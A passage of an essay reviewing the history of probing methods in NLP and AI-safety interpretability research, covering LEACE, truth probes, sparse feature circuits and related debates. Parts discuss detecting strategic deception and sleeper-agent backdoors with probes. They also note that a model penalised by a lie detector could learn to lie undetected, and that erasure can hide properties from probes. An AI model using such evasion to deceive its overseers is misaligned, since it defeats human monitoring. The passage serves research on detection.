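Most of these tests measure what a network has learned, which may not matter to someone who only wants to catch a model lying or a user asking for help with a weapon. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using instructions to be honest or deceptive, as Zou and colleagues had done. They then tested the probes on cases such as a model concealing insider trading. The probes separated deceptive responses from honest ones with AUROC scores between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, they caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

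For a detector like this, some of the old controls lose much of their force:

| Control | For a claim about what the model represents | For a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Essential | Shows whether the model's training contributes anything |
| Control task and selectivity | Useful, if the probe could memorise | Matters little if accuracy holds on new data |
| Removing or changing the property | Essential for a claim that the model uses it | Optional |
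| Text-only classifier | Useful | Essential |
| New kinds of data | Useful | Essential |

Suppose a probe for weapons requests works equally well on an untrained network. That would undermine a claim that the model has a concept of dangerous requests, but the probe would still catch them. Méloux and colleagues make a related distinction when they warn against assuming that a network computes whatever a probe can read from it, but a detector only needs the information to be readable.

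The result would still be informative, because it would suggest that the words alone reveal the request and that a text classifier that needs little compute could detect it. That's fine for weapons requests, but it would be a serious problem for lies, since researchers look inside a model to catch lies that nobody can see in the text. AISI's comparison of lie detectors had roughly this kind of baseline, the judge that read the models' written reasoning. Among the other recent papers, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used a random direction, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* used random labels, though the latter studied reasoning rather than misbehaviour.

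Training a probe on shuffled labels is useful even if the probe is meant only as a detector, because it can expose mistakes in the experiment. If the probe scores well above or below chance on held-out data, something is wrong with the data split, as in Marks's first experiment. Testing on texts from another source would reveal a flaw like the full stops in the ChatGPT dataset, but shuffling the labels wouldn't, because it breaks the link between the punctuation and the label.

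A detector also has to work at realistic rates of deception. Suppose one response in ten thousand is deceptive, and honest responses trigger the probe 1% of the time. Among a million responses, the probe would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The NLP papers contain little about this problem because part-of-speech probes weren't needed as alarms.

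An older result from Ravichander and colleagues matters more for safety than it did for grammar. They trained a model to hide an irrelevant letter from one classifier, but a new classifier could still find it. Similarly, if a company penalised its model whenever a lie detector fired, the model could end up lying without triggering that detector, and only a new probe would find the lies.

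## 2023 to 2026: joint papers, shared venues and commentaries

In June 2023, researchers from both communities published *LEACE*, which introduced a way to hide a property from every linear probe, including those trained afterwards. It came out four months before *Representation Engineering*, so some members of the two communities were already collaborating when Belinkov complained that safety researchers ignored earlier work. The lead author, Nora Belrose, worked at EleutherAI, which had also tried to improve CCS. The co-authors included Shauli Ravfogel, who had helped develop amnesic probing, and Ryan Cotterell, who had worked with Pimentel on information-theoretic probing.

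### How LEACE erases a property

Amnesic probing removed one direction after another until linear probes could no longer find the property. LEACE does the job in a single calculation, based on a fact about averages. Suppose a linear probe predicts w·h + b, and a convex loss, such as the log loss used to train ordinary probes, scores its predictions. No such probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation:

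E[h | class i] = E[h] for every class i.

If all the classes have the same average activation and the loss is convex, no linear probe does better than the best constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, a probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss it would get by always giving its average prediction for that class. Because the probe is linear, its average prediction for a class is its prediction for the class's average activation, so it is the same for every class. Always giving that prediction is therefore a constant guess that does at least as well as the probe. Conversely, Belrose and colleagues show that if the average activations differ, some linear probe gets a lower log loss than any constant guess.

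To erase a property, it is therefore enough to make the class averages equal. Many edits would do this, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average of all the activations. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two classes the formula simplifies to

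h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the two class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations.

The earlier two-coordinate example shows how LEACE differs from amnesic probing. True statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). Within each group, each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If half the statements are true, LEACE changes (h₁, h₂) to (0.8h₂, h₂). Both groups then average (0, 0), and the second coordinate keeps its value. Amnesic probing would start by removing the direction of the best classifier, (1, −0.8). The averages would still differ along the one remaining direction, where a new probe could classify about 68% of statements correctly. Amnesic probing would have to remove that direction too, which would set both coordinates to zero for every statement.

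Belrose and colleagues point out that three earlier methods could already make the averages equal. They added a proof that this condition is both necessary and sufficient, and a formula for the smallest edit. They took "guardedness", in which no probe of a given kind beats a constant guess, from earlier work by Ravfogel and others. EleutherAI contributed its Pythia models and an interest in testing the method on much larger networks than BERT.

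The guarantee concerns average loss, so it doesn't cover every use of a linear score. Suppose a quarter of the true statements score 3, the rest score −1, and every false statement scores 0. Both groups average 0, so a probe trained on these scores with the log loss learns nothing. But a false statement outscores a true one three times out of four. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which still uses LEACE as its main general erasure method, warns that a linear score can be informative under AUROC, a measure of ranking, even when the averages are equal. Safety researchers usually report AUROC for lie detectors, so someone who erases a property with LEACE and then tests for it with AUROC could get a confusing result.

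Nonlinear probes may still find the property. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear probe requires either damaging the activations or knowing in detail how the data arose.

### Amnesic probing, repeated

Belrose and colleagues reran amnesic probing on BERT with 18 coarse part-of-speech tags. After 20 rounds, the older procedure had removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still predict tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags.

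The two methods also produced different results for where BERT uses parts of speech. The older procedure did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. The LEACE result is more believable because the older procedure deletes hundreds of dimensions, which makes it hard to tell whether the harm comes from losing the property or from losing everything else. Ordinary probes are most accurate for parts of speech at earlier layers, which is consistent with Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that probe accuracy is a poor guide to what a model uses.

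Because LEACE does so little damage, it can erase a property from every layer in turn, which the paper calls concept scrubbing. The table shows how well several models predicted text after scrubbing, in bits per byte (lower is better). SAL is one of the three earlier methods.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
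| Parts of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.57 |
| Parts of speech erased with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.17 |
| Guessing from word frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The random-direction control comes from Elazar and colleagues, as Belrose and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that erasing a few random directions does less harm. Someone who used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much these models depend on parts of speech.

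LEACE may overestimate the models' reliance on parts of speech too. After scrubbing, both Pythia models in the table did worse than a list of word frequencies, which contains no grammar. A model that had lost only its grammar should at least match that list, so the edits probably also pushed later layers into states that never occurred in training. The models seem to rely on linearly readable parts of speech, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

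### Truthfulness probes that don't transfer

LEACE applied an NLP method to large models. In 2024 an NLP group studied truth, the property safety researchers favoured. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. Belinkov was the senior author, and an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy helped fund the work. The paper cites Belinkov's review next to work by Burns, Zou, and Levinstein and Herrmann.

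Earlier researchers mostly read activations at the end of the prompt or the answer. Orgad and colleagues let the model write freely and read the activations at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUC scores for Mistral-7b-instruct, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Trivia | Pronouns (Winobias) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
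| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Changing where the probe reads made a large difference, and the safety papers had paid little attention to it.

Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes rarely did better than a baseline that uses only the model's confidence in the words of its answer. Most scores were above 0.5, which at first seemed to support a universal representation of truth. But a probe trained on trivia could do fairly well on another dataset by detecting only the model's confidence, which is available from its outputs. Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning.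 They also transferred from trivia to mathematics, for which there was no explanation.

Orgad and colleagues scored these transfer tests with max(AUC, 1 − AUC), so a probe that ranked every answer backwards would get a perfect score. CCS had used a similar rule, which made weak probes look better. The rule favours the claim that Orgad and colleagues ended up rejecting, so it does little to weaken their conclusion, but it makes a score above 0.5 very easy to get.

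In another experiment, the model answered each question 30 times, and the researchers selected the answer that the probe scored as most likely to be right. For some kinds of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the model's usual answer, mainly where the model had no consistent preference for the right answer. The activations can therefore contain information that would improve the model's answers. The result doesn't solve ARC's problem, because the researchers had trained the probe on correctly labelled answers from the same task.

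Other researchers disagree about transfer. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found evidence of a shared representation of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that more capable models had more consistent truth directions. Probes trained on plain statements worked on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but for only four in the smaller models. The paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, though, so a probe barely better than chance would pass.

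*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) supports Orgad and colleagues. Probes trained on different tasks pointed in very different directions, and combining several probes didn't give reliable transfer either. The failure to transfer is better evidence than the different directions, which are weak evidence on their own because Fabien Roger had found twenty orthogonal probes that all did about the same job. A reasonable reading of these papers is that varied training data and larger models help, but nobody should trust a truth probe on a new kind of task without testing it there and comparing it with the model's own confidence.

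### Circuits for grammar, and a probe that learned the wrong thing

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, then the favourite tool of mechanistic interpretability, to study subject–verb agreement, one of the oldest tests in NLP interpretability. They adapted their sentences from a 2021 ACL paper co-written by two of them, Belinkov and Aaron Mueller.

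They wanted to find which SAE features cause a model to choose "is" or "are". Take the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a feature a is the change in m when the researcher runs the first input but gives a the value it has on the second:

effect(a) = m(first input, with a set to its second value) − m(first input).

Measuring this separately for every feature would take far too many runs. A cheaper estimate multiplies the slope of m with respect to a by the change in a:

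effect(a) ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a_second − a_first).

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once. The researchers used a slower but more accurate version that averages the slope over several points between the two values. They kept the features with the largest effects and called the result a circuit.

In the small model Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The comparison somewhat favours features, because the circuits also include error terms for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and one error term can contain a lot of information. Removing some of these terms badly damaged the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits can be sparse in neurons too. It cites Giulianelli and colleagues'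 2018 experiment on grammatical number.

One circuit dealt with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detected the number of the main subject, others the start or end of the inserted clause, and a third set promoted singular or plural verbs. Giulianelli and colleagues showed that a model used number information, and Marks and colleagues also suggested how such information reached the verb, although the 86-node circuit they examined by hand accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance.

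A second experiment is closer to AI safety. Marks and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. The probe could fit the labels by learning either profession or gender, the same ambiguity that ARC had described. Marks's team then applied a method they called SHIFT. They found the 67 features the probe relied on, read examples of text that activated each one, and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

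| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst group's accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original probe had mostly learned gender. After SHIFT and retraining, the probe did nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers fixed it without using any balanced labels. They tried the same method with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

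This is one of the better answers to ARC's ambiguity so far, since it replaces the missing labels with a person's judgment about what a feature means. But that person has to recognise the unwanted features. This is easy with features for female names and pronouns, but might be much harder with a feature for "what a human would believe", as opposed to what is true. The paper thanks Stephen Casper, Ryan Greenblatt and Neel Nanda for discussing the ideas behind this experiment, so two of the people who had criticised safety researchers' use of probes also helped to improve it.

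### People who worked on both sides

*Sparse Feature Circuits* is hard to classify under Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule, which sorts papers by their lead authors. Its two corresponding authors were Mueller, who came from NLP, and Samuel Marks, who had an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy and had published his XOR experiments on a forum. Their coauthors Belinkov and David Bau shared another Open Philanthropy alignment grant.

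Samuel Bowman moved further, from comparing trained networks with random ones in 2018 to later working on alignment at Anthropic. Much of what he brought with him concerned datasets and human judges. Researchers used a reading-comprehension dataset he had helped build for NLP to test whether people can supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their own, and Julian Michael and colleagues used it in their work on debate.

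Bowman also returned to probing in 2024, when he co-authored an Anthropic report on using probes to detect "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, the probe was the difference between average activations on contrast pairs, such as "yes" and "no" in reply to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. It detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99% without being trained on examples of that behaviour.

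The report attributed the high score to triggered and ordinary prompts producing such different activations that many directions separate them. If so, the score is encouraging for detection but is weak evidence that the direction represents danger. Bowman's 2018 comparison with untrained networks had supported a similar conclusion.

Ravfogel and Belinkov didn't change fields in the same way. They brought erasure methods and careful baselines to projects with safety researchers, and gained access to larger models, new questions and, in Belinkov's case, funding. The careers of a few well-known people don't show how many others crossed over.

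### Workshops as meeting points

In 2023 Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to ACL conferences and to BlackboxNLP, which he had helped found. He said people who disagreed with other approaches should come too, because meeting at common conferences would help the community grow. That December, BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability and invited researchers from that community. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the panel discussed the divide, and Nanda conceded that his community's new interest in peer review hadn't extended to specialist NLP venues.

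Nanda had himself submitted a paper to that year's workshop, with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, on Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found that MLP probes could read the state of the board from the model's activations but linear probes did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well if the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". They then changed the model's predicted moves by editing its activations along the probe's directions, the kind of causal test BlackboxNLP's regulars had been asking for. The paper also illustrates Belinkov's warning that a probe can find only what someone thought to label.

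The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, in July 2024, brought researchers from the two fields together outside an NLP venue. Its seven organisers included Nanda, Lawrence Chan and Max Tegmark, along with at least two people from NLP, Mor Geva and Kayo Yin. ICML hosted another in 2026. Safety researchers accepted a general machine learning conference more readily than an ACL one, but their papers were less likely to reach reviewers there who knew the probing literature.

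In 2025, Mueller, Atticus Geiger, Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues released MIB, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, and BlackboxNLP based a shared task on it. One part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a given variable. On this part, a supervised causal method did best, and SAE features did no better than plain neurons. Shared tasks, in which teams compete on the same problem, have a long history in NLP. They make it hard to omit a baseline because everyone's scores appear side by side.

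A workshop's list of organisers is better evidence of goodwill between the two fields than of contact between them, because a few people can organise a workshop that most of their colleagues never attend.

### What "mechanistic" means

The confusion over the word "mechanistic" is the subject of Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper, *Mechanistic?*. They distinguish four meanings:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, explaining at least part of how it gets from input to output.
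- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a network's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** research by people from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural:** any research on interpretability, especially of language models.

Applying these to four earlier papers gives some strange results.

| Paper | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
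|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues, 2018 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Giulianelli and colleagues, 2018 | Arguably | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's report on induction heads, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Representation Engineering*, 2023 | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Representation Engineering* presented its method as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, but the narrow cultural meaning of that term includes the paper because its lead authors came from the alignment community. That meaning excludes the work of Giulianelli and colleagues, who changed a model's activations to find out what information it used. Some researchers want a stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet this definition because they explain only one step.

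Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the split to a historical accident, the newcomers' move from computer vision to language. The two groups later repeated the same arguments, such as whether correlations are enough and how complex a probe may be.

This account fits most of the evidence about probing controls but fits the research questions less well. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the newcomers' goals and methods as a direct continuation of NLP interpretability, but ARC's concern about cases that humans label wrongly had no close precedent in that field. *Mechanistic?* is mainly about a community and its name, so this exception is largely outside its scope.

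They also explain why NLP researchers began calling their own work mechanistic. The term excited students, and charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars for research under that name. They also joke about the free pizza at student societies that discuss AI risk over meals. A change of label can therefore make the two fields appear to have merged even if neither reads more of the other's papers.

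Saphra and Wiegreffe argue for connection because both groups are curious about the same systems and think people should understand the tools they use. They credit newcomers from the alignment community with much of the field's popularity, and warn that this community may lose interest and move its funding elsewhere. There were already signs of contact when their paper came out in October 2024. *LEACE* had been out for more than a year and *Sparse Feature Circuits* for seven months. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge such signs, including mixed lists of speakers at workshops, so their picture of two separate communities describes 2022 and 2023 better than late 2024.

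Safety researchers published little in rebuttal. Olah and Nanda both discussed the paper with Saphra and Wiegreffe before publication. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report a more direct defence, that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into model behaviour than the older work did. That is a fair defence of the work on induction heads, which explained how pairs of attention heads interact, but it doesn't apply to a paper that trains a probe and reports its accuracy.

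### Whose criticism people listened to

By 2025 the argument had moved from missing citations to whether outside critics could change anyone's mind. Two papers reported poor results for SAEs within weeks of each other. AxBench was built mostly by NLP researchers, while the study by Kantamneni and colleagues had Nanda as senior author. That December, Nanda led a post arguing that efforts to reverse-engineer large models had made too little progress and that researchers should turn to more practical goals.

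An AxBench co-author argued in 2026 that most of the negative evaluations of SAEs had little effect on opinion, which shifted only when influential insiders began to agree with them. In the co-author's view, the evidence had not justified the initial enthusiasm for SAEs, but the later loss of interest was also excessive.

The order of events is consistent with this complaint, but it is hard to separate the effect of who made the criticism from the effect of its quality. The tests by Kantamneni and colleagues were thorough and would have been persuasive from anyone. The two studies also came out so close together that nobody can say what effect AxBench would have had alone. The complaint is still plausible because something similar had happened with probes. NLP researchers had published random-network baselines by 2018, but many safety researchers first encountered the idea in Alignment Forum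 posts by Roger and Marks, who ran versions of it.

Nanda's change of direction partly confirms Saphra and Wiegreffe's warning that the alignment community might turn away from mechanistic interpretability. But it may have helped probing, because building a simple probe that detects bad behaviour is the kind of practical goal he recommended.

### Surveys that treat probing as one method

Recent surveys no longer present the two literatures separately, but they differ in how much of the older one they cover. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has about thirty authors. Most worked at safety organisations or AI companies, including Apollo Research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics included Bau, Geva and Casper.

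Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who come from neither community, say that probing came from NLP and that people now often class it as mechanistic. They explain Conneau's tasks and give pseudo-code for a linear probe. The pseudo-code ends with accuracy on a held-out test set and has no control baseline, so a newcomer who followed it would probe roughly as researchers did in 2017. They also write that the two communities shared the goal of AI safety, which was not true of many of the NLP researchers.

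*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 review, goes much further. Its 27 authors include Yanai Elazar, who led the work on amnesic probing, Naomi Saphra, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the early paper on linear probes with Alain. Its chapter on probing covers control tasks, description length and amnesic probing before it gets to sleeper agents. It asks researchers to:

1. report a control task;
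2. use the simplest probe that will do;
3. test causal claims by changing the activations;
4. show results for every layer, as well as the best one;
5. keep claims about what is encoded separate from claims about what the model uses;
6. repeat the experiment with different random seeds and data splits.

All but the last of these come directly from the arguments of 2018 to 2022. The review also recommends comparing probes with ones trained on random representations, though this is not on its list. According to the review, probes are suitable for finding candidates to test and for early detection, but not as the sole basis for judging whether a model is safe.

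Its account of control tasks is less careful. It describes them as assigning random labels to inputs but omits that, in Hewitt and Liang's version, a word keeps the same random label in the training and test data. The control depends on this consistency. If every test example got a fresh random label, no probe could beat chance, however much it had memorised, and selectivity would just be accuracy on the real task minus chance.

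The review also suggests that a control task can show whether a probe relied on spurious features, but control tasks use random labels, which can't show this. A probe that detects ChatGPT's writing by its full stops would still appear highly selective, because it would fail on random labels.
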